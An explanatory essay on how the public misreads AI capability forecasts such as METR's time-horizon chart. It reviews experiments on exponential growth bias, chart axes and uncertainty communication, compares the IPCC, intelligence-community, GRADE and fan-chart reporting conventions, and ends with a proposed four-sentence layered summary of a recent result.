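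A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's benchmark progress has probably accelerated, but the amount is still quite uncertain. Accepting the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration largely requires trusting METR. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle that claim, because much of the evidence is ambiguous. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

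## Experiments on how readers understand trends and uncertainty

Even an accurate forecast can mislead people who misjudge the growth it describes or the uncertainty around it. Researchers have studied both kinds of mistake, mostly using examples from disease outbreaks, official statistics and scientific findings. AI forecasts present information in the same ways, including doubling times, logarithmic axes and error bars.

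### Underestimating exponential growth

People who continue an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low, a mistake psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria, 90% of participants' estimates were below half the correct value and two-thirds were below a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

A follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes these mistakes with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

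$$\alpha\, e^{\beta b}$$

Here *α* is 1 or slightly more, and *β* is the share of the true exponent that people take into account, which was typically below 0.2. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, every doubling seems to take five times as long as it does. A seven-month doubling time would seem to be 35 months, so people would expect a time horizon to roughly double in three years, when it would really grow 35-fold. Showing people a longer series didn't improve their guesses.

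In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made much smaller mistakes when extrapolating a decreasing series than an increasing one, and about a quarter of those who saw the decreasing series as numbers extrapolated it correctly. Forecasters can sometimes use this by inverting a measure, for example by reporting the cost of a task instead of how many tasks a dollar buys.

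Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend the trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, as they are on capability charts.

The wording of a growth rate also makes a large difference. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) describes a March 2020 experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The researchers gave the students a scenario in which 974 infections grow to about a million in 30 days, told them not to use calculators, and randomly assigned each student to one of four versions of the problem.

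| Growth described as | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

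The last column counts only underestimates, so it leaves out a student who answered "ten days". Even so, students made fewer underestimates when given the doubling time than when given the percentage, and fewer when asked for a length of time than when asked for a number of cases. Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Of the students who were asked to estimate cases, more than 80% thought that other people's answers would be too low.

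The students also judged the benefit of slower growth more accurately in units of time. The median student estimated that preventive measures that lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight would avoid 82,000 cases in a month, but the correct number was about 984,000. Students asked how much longer it would take to reach a million cases gave a median answer of 50 days, which was correct. The effect of slower AI progress may likewise be easier to understand as a delay. For example, starting from a 40-hour horizon, a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 would delay a one-month horizon by about seven months.

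Students did best when asked when growth would cross a threshold. They could work out the date because the experimenters had fixed the growth rate. For AI, such a date is a projection claim. A forecaster who gives one to the public has to assume a future growth rate, and people may remember the date but forget the assumption.

### Logarithmic and linear charts

On a logarithmic axis, a steady exponential trend is a straight line, which people extend well. But they can also misread such an axis badly. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Participants had to say in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more, answer a similar question about an invented infection,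 and predict total deaths a week ahead. The researchers' regression results imply these success rates:

| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Compare increases in real deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Compare increases for an invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Predict deaths within a statistical model's 95% range | 41% | 30% |

Guessing between two periods would give about 50%, so a score of 10% means the logarithmic graph led people to the wrong answer. They probably took a flatter line to mean fewer additional deaths, when it meant a smaller percentage increase. A question about percentages might have favored the logarithmic graph. The predictions are harder to explain this way, because people who saw the logarithmic graph tended to predict too many deaths rather than too few.

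Romano and colleagues also conclude that the choice of axis changes policy preferences, but their evidence for this is weak. In a direct comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, preferred reopening date, willingness to wear masks or support for a mask tax. Significant differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the graph. The graph affected some of those answers, so adjusting for them can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made comparable.

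A Canadian experiment found no effect on opinions either. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, showed 2,500 people a linear graph, a logarithmic graph or no graph. The three groups had essentially the same support for stay-at-home orders and the same expectations about when people would return to work. More than half of participants already gave the orders the highest possible support, which left little room for a graph to increase it. The result may not carry over to graphs about AI, because opinions about AI may be less settled.

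Logarithmic axes did better in a smaller study. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several invented outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the two slowest outbreaks, people underestimated growth less with a logarithmic axis. For the faster ones, the main problem was a linear axis that ran to 10,000 cases when the outbreak had not yet reached 1,000, which made early growth look nearly flat.

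The researchers had explained logarithmic scales to the volunteers first, which may be why their results differ from those of Romano and colleagues. The volunteers were also self-selected and heard about the study through social media, so the results may not apply to a general audience.

METR's chart would also obscure early growth if it used a linear axis. If the axis reached 40 hours, a one-hour horizon would be at 2.5% of its height, and nearly everything before 2025 would look flat. A logarithmic axis makes the early trend visible, but readers may then miss that the latest doubling added slightly more hours than all the earlier ones combined. Labeling several points with their time horizons would let readers see both, although none of these experiments tested that.

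### Words, ranges and trust

Some scientists and journalists leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and one experiment on the BBC News website. They note that earlier research found people differ considerably in what they understand by words such as "likely", so readers may take different probabilities from the same verbal statement.

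In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people unemployed. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that the estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table compares texts that added a range or a verbal statement of uncertainty with texts that gave only the estimate, across all four online experiments. Differences are in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

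| Effect compared with giving only the number | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range barely reduced readers' trust in the source, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced it more. Some loss of trust in the number itself is reasonable, because someone who learns that a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours should rely less on the figure of 12.

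Participants thought "an estimated 116,000" was no more uncertain than "116,000", and "around 101,000" was no more uncertain than "101,000". Readers may therefore not realize that a horizon of "about 12 hours" is uncertain.

In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, people did not find a number detectably more uncertain when its range was wider. Some people saw a range half as wide as the original, and others saw one twice as wide. The researchers suggest that people didn't have enough context to know whether a range was wide. If readers of AI forecasts react in the same way, they may notice that a horizon has an interval without realizing that its upper end is 12 times its lower end. A forecaster could supply that context by explaining how much progress each end would imply.

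AI forecasts are contested, and people might use any admission of uncertainty to dismiss a result they dislike. The fourth experiment tested this with statistics on migration to Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but stating the uncertainty affected them much as it affected everyone else.

In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the unemployment rate agreed to answer questions about it. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the reported rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. However, these readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians.

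All of these statistics described the past or present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with COVID-19 figures and added a forecast. Their first study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, gave similar results. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

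In their second study, 2,309 people in Britain read about either the past week's average daily deaths or the following week's. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, and one version included a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust in the number or the source, but people who saw it rated the forecast as no more uncertain than people who saw only the 591 did. This may be partly why trust did not fall.

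Other studies found stronger reactions. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people said they trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which a quarter to a half of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Most readers probably accept ranges, but a minority may not.

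These experiments also leave out much of the uncertainty in AI forecasts. Kerr and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, about the number itself, from indirect uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it, but their experiments tested only direct uncertainty. METR's confidence interval expresses direct uncertainty, whereas doubts about whether its tasks resemble real work are indirect and hard to express as a range. It is also unclear whether people would react to a forecast for 2030 as they did to one for the following week.

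### Mistaking an average for an individual outcome

Even people who notice an error bar may misunderstand what it covers. A confidence interval for an average shows how precisely researchers have estimated that average, while a prediction interval shows where an individual result is likely to fall and is usually much wider.

Suppose AI shortens tasks by 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the average saving would run from about 15% to 25% after 100 tasks, and from 19.5% to 20.5% after 10,000. The extra data would not make the next task any more predictable. If the savings follow a bell curve, about one task in five would still take longer with AI, and 95% of tasks would fall between 29% longer and 69% shorter.

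Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, compared confidence intervals with prediction intervals. People who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and underestimated how much individual results varied. They were also willing to pay more for the treatment than people who saw prediction intervals.

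In a second experiment, changing the scale of the axis reduced the mistake, but prediction intervals and hypothetical outcome plots (animations that show one possible result after another) worked better. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments and found that even experts confused the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

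Readers can easily make the same mistake with a time horizon. GPT-5 failed every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks near its horizon. Testing it on more tasks would narrow the interval around the horizon but not make the model more reliable on any task. An employer needs to know how results vary from task to task, which METR's error bars don't show.

Marking the average on a chart may lead people to judge the size of an effect by the distance between two averages and ignore the spread. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested intervals, probability curves, dot plots and animated outcomes, each with and without the average. Adding the average only slightly biased people's estimates and decisions, so removing the dots from METR's chart would probably help less than explaining what the bars leave out.

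### Published misreadings of METR's chart

None of the experiments above used a forecast of AI capability. They mostly tested whether people understand a growth rate or a range, and did not test whether people apply a result from one kind of work to another. Published accounts of METR's chart contain both kinds of mistake, but they don't show how many readers were misled.

The Sky News article that Coast FM republished has a problem with its rate claim as well as with the transfer claim in "twice as good". It explains an exponential trend as "a doubling in growth", but on METR's trend the horizon doubles while the doubling time stays the same. If the growth rate also doubled each time, the doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half, then to less than two, and the horizon would be infinite within 14 months.

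The article also reports that the result for Claude Opus 4.6 showed the trend speeding up, but later says that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". The second statement better fits the wide interval for that system. The article explains the 50% success rate and warns that a business couldn't rely on it, but only after the alarming opening.

Other accounts leave out the success rate. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the chart shows that the length of tasks AI models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months. It doesn't explain that "successfully" means half the time, which makes the claim about transfer to real work sound stronger than it is. If 80% horizons are still about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about eight hours.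 A manager who knew only the 40-hour figure might assign the system work it would often fail to finish.

Some social media posts made a more direct mistake about transfer. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complains that posts about METR's original paper applied its findings to tasks in general, which the paper did not do, and that none even considered that results for software might not carry over to other kinds of thinking. One reason to expect a difference, according to Marcus, is that developers can generate and check extra training data more easily for software than for many other subjects.

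More careful commentary can make a similar unsupported inference. Benjamin Todd explains that AI hasn't automated most office work because real jobs involve deciding what needs to be done, coordinating with colleagues and working on projects that last for days or weeks. Todd then writes that the time horizon graph suggests this is about to change. But the graph is direct evidence only about the length of projects. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and involve no colleagues, so a system could reach a horizon of several weeks and still be poor at deciding what needs to be done or working with others.

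The Star reports that optimists use the chart to argue that artificial general intelligence is close, while some people worried about AI safety use it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Both arguments depend on a projection claim, that growth will continue, and a transfer claim, that it will extend far beyond software. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's own technical staff, said there were "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph", in a remark quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson.

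## Reporting conventions and how they fit capability forecasts

Researchers can prevent some of these misreadings by saying which of their conclusions they would defend. Thomas Kwa did this for METR's time-horizon paper in January 2026. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts, medical reviewers and central bankers have developed more formal conventions, each of which suits some of the four claims better than others.

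### What Kwa defends and what Kwa doesn't

In the January note for METR, Kwa stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six to seven months, and the straight-line projection of a one-month horizon in 2030. Kwa considers these two estimates more important than any single system's horizon.

The slope is fairly robust to errors in individual horizon estimates because the horizons span such a wide range. Kwa says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A line drawn from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 has a doubling time of 5.4 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.5 months if it was three seconds, so a sixfold error at one end changes the doubling time by about a month. Kwa is less sure about the speed-up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

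METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa has "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

People can't delegate every task shorter than five hours to an AI system with a five-hour horizon, because some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

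Kwa says the present data cannot support any claim about 99% reliability, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. A system that fails one time in 20 would have a 21% chance of passing all of 30 tasks, but practically no chance of passing all of 300.

The projected date has held up worst. By November 2026, leading systems had horizons of about a working week, and even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would reach one month in early 2028. The slope Kwa defended summarized past growth reasonably well, but recent growth had already put the latest systems well above the long-run line.

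### The International AI Safety Report

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain the same trend to governments. They write that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems will be able by 2030 to complete "well-scoped software engineering tasks" that take people several days. In the next sentence, they add that it is unclear how far the improvement will extend to areas where training data is scarcer and performance is harder to judge. This wording states the condition, names the kind of task and separates the forecast from the question of whether it transfers to other work. They later add that the projection assumes an 80% success rate, which is probably too low for many professional uses.

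The list of key developments near the front is worded less carefully. It says that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The underlying figure is again 80% success, so an agent given ten such tasks would have only an 11% chance of completing them all.

"By 2030" is also ambiguous, because it can mean by the start or the end of the year. If the 80% horizon was 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and doubled every seven months, it would be 58 hours at the start of 2030 and 190 hours at the end.

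The condition failed within months because growth was faster than one doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would have passed three hours around the middle of 2027. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, though on its enlarged suite, which may account for some of the difference. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, since it applied only if the pace continued, but a minister who had planned around the date would have been unprepared. A conditional forecast is much more useful when it includes a probability that the condition will hold.

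Reports of a growth rate also need to state the period it covers. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* presents an update from the same project, in which the 50% horizon grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. This implies a doubling time of less than four and a half months, compared with seven months in the main report. The shorter figure is based on a few systems in one year, while the longer one is based on six years of data at 80% success.

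The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a headline finding that is harder to interpret. It states that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months", but that sentence doesn't specify what doubles. The same summary reports much more clearly that AI models complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

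### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for the probability that a statement is true and another for the quality of the evidence behind it. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use these two ratings to judge their confidence, on five levels from very low to very high. If the evidence supports a probability, they can also give a likelihood, such as "likely" for at least 66%.

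The likelihood and confidence scales measure different things. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and someone who has never seen it might both put the chance of heads at 50%, the first with very high confidence and the second with very low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

They also list six levels of precision, from a quantity too poorly understood for any confidence rating to one with a full probability distribution. In between, authors may know only the direction of an effect, its order of magnitude, a range or the probability of an outcome. The four claims belong at different levels:

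- The existence claim, for tasks like METR's, has enough support for a plain statement. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state overwhelming findings as facts.
- The rate claim calls for a range and an explanation of what determines its ends.
- The projection claim also calls for a range, but authors should rate the assumed growth pattern separately from what follows if it holds.
- The transfer claim rarely supports more than a direction. Horizons at work appear to be shorter than benchmark horizons, but the size of the gap is poorly known.

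The IPCC system is the best general fit for capability forecasts because of its rule about rating conditional findings separately. A forecaster can have high confidence that a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027 at the present pace, but low confidence that the pace will last.

Experts tend to underestimate their uncertainty about whether they have the right model, and groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, which would also help with capability forecasts.

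Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found inconsistent use of the scales in the IPCC's fifth assessment and unclear distinctions between them. Authors can also raise their confidence just by widening the range. A forecaster might have medium confidence that the doubling time is between 3.7 and 5.1 months and high confidence that it is between 3 and 7 months. Both statements can be right, so a confidence rating means little unless readers know which range it refers to.

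Agreement between methods can also mislead if they share a weakness. Mastrandrea and colleagues consider evidence strongest when it comes from several independent lines, but METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index are not fully independent of each other.

### The intelligence directive

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the rules for intelligence analysis in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive defines seven probability bands, each with two permitted terms. Some of these terms also appear in the IPCC's scale, but with different probability ranges.

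| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not; roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain; almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% probability "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". So an AI forecaster who writes "likely" should also give the numerical probability.

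ODNI does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A forecaster following the rule might write: "A one-month horizon by the end of 2027 is likely (55–80%). Our confidence in this judgment is low, because few of the longest tasks have measured human completion times." Readers might take "likely, with low confidence" to mean a lower probability.

Other parts of the directive suit the projection claim especially well. Analysts must state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change their judgment. They must also say how a judgment differs from the previous one, which is especially important when a forecast moves by a year or more between updates, as the AI Futures Project's did in 2026.

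The weak point is the confidence scale. According to a critique written in 2019 and released by National Intelligence University (2024), the original 2007 directive never defined confidence levels, and agencies then adopted different criteria. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The 2015 revision required likelihood and confidence to be stated in separate sentences, but this did not end the confusion. One analyst thought the agencies were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales."

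Likelihood and confidence are also not fully separable. The critique gives an invented example in which analysts judge that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, but have low confidence in that judgment. This combination makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. A forecaster who gives a 97% chance of automated research by 2028 on the basis of a few staff surveys makes the same mistake.

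If all four claims in a capability forecast were rated "moderate confidence", the ratings would hide the differences that readers need to see. The reason for a rating is more useful than the rating itself, because readers who know that "experts guessed the human times for most tasks over eight hours" can see what is wrong with the evidence and how to fix it.

### Indirect evidence in medicine

Medical reviewers often have good evidence about a slightly different question from the one a doctor is asking. For example, a drug may have worked in adults when the patient is a child. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, calls this problem indirectness, and the transfer claim has essentially the same problem.

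The review *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* summarizes GRADE, in which reviewers rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high and other studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, imprecise or inconsistent results, indirect evidence, or signs that unfavorable studies went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is.

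To judge indirectness, reviewers compare the studies with the target question on four points: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) advises them to judge how likely each substantial difference is to change the size of the effect. The more likely a change is, the stronger the case for lowering the rating. An employer can use the same four points to judge what a time horizon means for the firm.

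| Point of comparison | METR's tests | The employer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Self-contained software and research tasks | The firm's own projects |
| Intervention | An AI agent with the tools METR provides | An agent with the firm's data and permissions |
| Comparison | Skilled people new to the task | Staff who know the project |
| Outcome | A scoring program passes the result | A manager can use the result |

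All four differences could change the length of the horizon. Familiarity with the project alone could change it severalfold, judging by METR's own software issues. A claim that the firm will see the same horizon as METR therefore deserves a low rating. Although the evidence is indirect, the claim that AI will keep improving at the firm's tasks deserves a higher rating, because METR found roughly exponential growth in every domain where its method worked.

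GRADE also ties the wording of a finding to the strength of the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard phrases. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably" reduces it when certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the effects are "very uncertain".

METR's second developer trial shows how this would work. The trial was randomized, so its rating starts at high certainty. The rating drops one level for risk of bias, because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and another for imprecision, because both confidence intervals included zero. That leaves low certainty, which is worded as "AI may have shortened these developers' tasks." Applying the result to late-2026 tools would mean lowering the rating again for indirectness. The social media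 posts that announced an 18% productivity boost used the wording for high certainty.

GRADE fits the other claims less well. Time-horizon trends don't come from randomized trials, so their rating would start at low certainty, even though no trial could measure such a trend. Reviewers could raise the rating because growth from seconds to days is a very large effect, but that rule is meant for treatments. GRADE also has no procedure for rating a projected date. A trial can show that a drug works in patients like those it enrolled, but a forecast for 2028 is about AI systems that nobody can test yet.

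### Fan charts and scenarios

A fan chart shows a forecaster's central path surrounded by widening bands that indicate how probable other paths are. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, the Bank of England published its most likely path for growth and inflation this way each quarter. In April 2024, a review by former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke concluded that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention. Bernanke recommended scrapping them, putting less emphasis on the central forecast and publishing more scenarios. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations.

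A fan chart suits the rate claim and short projections from it, where the trend is assumed to continue and the main uncertainty is its speed. The fan quickly becomes too wide to be useful as the projection gets longer. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, doubling times between 3 and 6.5 months give a range of about 500 to about 10,000 hours after two years, or three months to five years of work. The Bank of England's fan charts had a similar problem. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reports that they had become wider and wider as uncertainty grew.

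Even a wide fan chart can leave out the most important possibility, a break in the trend like the one in OpenAI's pretraining data. Scenarios handle breaks better because each starts with an assumption about what happens. Reuters (2026) reports that the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios in April because of the Iran war. In the mildest, oil and gas prices follow the futures markets, households cut spending by more than usual, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. Readers can check each assumption as prices come in and see which scenario is closest.

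Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. For stalling, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then leveled off. In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems can do many professional tasks that take people a month, while in the stalling scenario they can do tasks that take people hours but still need a lot of human support. By November 2026, leading systems had already passed that task length on METR's tests, so progress could still stall, but probably at a higher level than the scenario describes.

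The OECD's analysis treats all four scenarios as plausible, and Bengio and colleagues report little expert consensus on which is most likely. A government can use the scenarios to test whether a plan would work in each one, but it needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on preparing for any of them. Without probabilities, readers may also pick the scenario that suits them. For the projection claim, a small set of scenarios with a rough probability for each would work better than a fan chart or a list without probabilities.

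Central forecasts still have defenders. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, argues that the Bank's central forecast will remain central to its policy committee's work, despite the scenarios. People making decisions often want one best guess, and if forecasters don't supply it, journalists will probably work one out themselves.

The Bank also conditions its central forecast on the interest rates that markets expect, although its own committee sets the rate. Bernanke wanted the Bank to be "exceptionally clear" about where it disagreed with the markets. AI forecasts are similar when they assume that nobody slows development, because some of their readers could slow it. Forecasters who expect a slowdown should say so next to the date.

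### Multiplying the claims together

A decision may depend on several claims at once. The probability that all of them are true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the next if that one is true, and so on:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\cdot P(B \mid A)\cdot P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a software company wants to know whether AI will be able to do its month-long projects by the end of 2027. A forecaster might give these probabilities, which are invented:

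- 0.95 that time horizons keep growing in a regular way
- 0.7 that they reach one month by the end of 2027, given regular growth
- 0.4 that a system with that horizon can do the company's month-long projects, given both of the above

The product is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.27. The 0.7 includes the rate claim, because a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 must double about every six and a half months or faster to reach 167 hours in time. The forecaster is nearly certain of the trend and fairly confident of the date, but the outcome the company cares about is unlikely.

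Writing the numbers down shows where to look for more evidence. Raising the last probability from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the product from 13% to 40%. Moving the first probability from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the product by less than three points. So the company would learn more from trying AI on its own projects than from another year of trend data.

When forecasts use words instead of numbers, readers can easily miss that several likely findings may be unlikely to all be true. On the IPCC's scale, three linked findings can each be "likely", at 66%, while the chance that all three are true is 29%, which counts as "unlikely".

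The most common mistake is to treat the steps as independent. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI developers would soon compress six years of progress into two. Their estimate rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. If that condition has a 30% chance of being met, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.18, or 5.4%. Multiplying 0.3 by the original 8% would give 2.4%, less than half as much.

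Multiplying the probabilities of connected steps can also give a result that is too high. If benchmark scores rise quickly because developers train on tasks that a computer can check, a one-month horizon reached by the end of 2027 would be weaker evidence about performance on ordinary projects than the same horizon reached more slowly. The 0.4 therefore has to apply specifically to systems that reach the horizon on the fast schedule.

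Another mistake is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. In the pilot study, 5.4 points of the 8% come from cases where AI beats researchers on month-long projects, and the other 2.6 come from cases where it doesn't. Similarly, AI might be able to do the software company's projects before any system has a one-month horizon, perhaps because several copies can split the work. If that has a 10% chance in the cases where growth falls short, it adds about three points, raising the total from 27% to 30%.

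A forecaster can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%. The later probabilities should often be much higher than 80%, because if the first seven steps have happened, AI is already doing very well. Forecasters can check the product by also estimating the probability of the final outcome directly. If the direct estimate is 50% and the product is 11%, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

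### A recent result in four sentences

METR's November 2026 result could be reported like this, with one sentence for each claim:

1. From 2019 to November 2026, in three rounds of METR's tests, the length of software and research tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time grew from seconds to about 40 hours (plausibly 20 to 80), assuming that experts judged the longest task times roughly correctly; a year of new systems without any gain on fresh tasks would break the pattern.
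2. METR's latest estimate is that this length doubles every 3.6 months, and its January estimates ranged from 3 to 6.5 months depending on the tasks and years included; all of them assume exponential growth, and timing people on more of the longest tasks could change them.
3. If the doubling time stays between 3 and 6.5 months, which the trend so far supports but can't guarantee, the first system with a one-month horizon (167 hours) will arrive between early 2027 and mid-2028, and a slower doubling would push that date back.
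4. AI will probably take longer to do month-long projects inside companies, with a delay of anywhere from almost nothing to three years, because Naam found horizons 33 to 41 times shorter in company records than on benchmarks; this assumes that the gap stays constant, and tests on fixed tasks from real jobs would narrow the range.

The range of 20 to 80 hours uses Kwa's rule of thumb that METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of two in each direction, and it may be too narrow for the newest systems. The longest delay in the last sentence is the time needed to close a 41-fold gap, or 5.4 doublings, at 6.5 months each. The projection still lacks the probability that the doubling time will stay in its stated range, which only the forecaster can supply.

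The one-line summary "AI will do a month of human work by June 2027" is misleading. It gives a firm date, but June 2027 assumes a doubling time of exactly 3.6 months and is one point in a range of about a year and a half. It also omits the 50% success rate and the condition that growth continues. The phrase "human work" extends a result on software and research tests to jobs in general.

Press reports make the same jump even when their sources are careful. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* accurately repeats the projection by Bengio and colleagues, including the word "if". It then adds that this is the scenario in which AI becomes "a real threat to jobs", although Bengio and colleagues had said that the tests might overstate progress on real work. The article also quotes their view that reliable automation of long or complex tasks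 is still infeasible.

### Is layered reporting worth the trouble?

The four sentences take about a minute to read, and many people will stop after the first. The usual solution is to put a short headline above them. ODNI requires analysts to give a clear main message up front. GRADE's summary tables do something similar for medical reviews by presenting the main results together with the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, according to the health information forum HIFA (2025). A headline for METR's result could be: "AI completes about half of week-long software tests. Month-long tests could follow in 2027 if the pace holds, but real projects may take years longer."

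People will copy the headline without the sentences beneath it, so it has to be accurate on its own. This one includes the success rate, the kind of task, the condition and the gap between tests and work, but omits the ranges and the evidence, which appear directly below. If only one qualification fits, it should be the one most likely to change the reader's decision. For an employer, that is usually whether test results transfer to real work. For a legislator, it may be the early end of the range.

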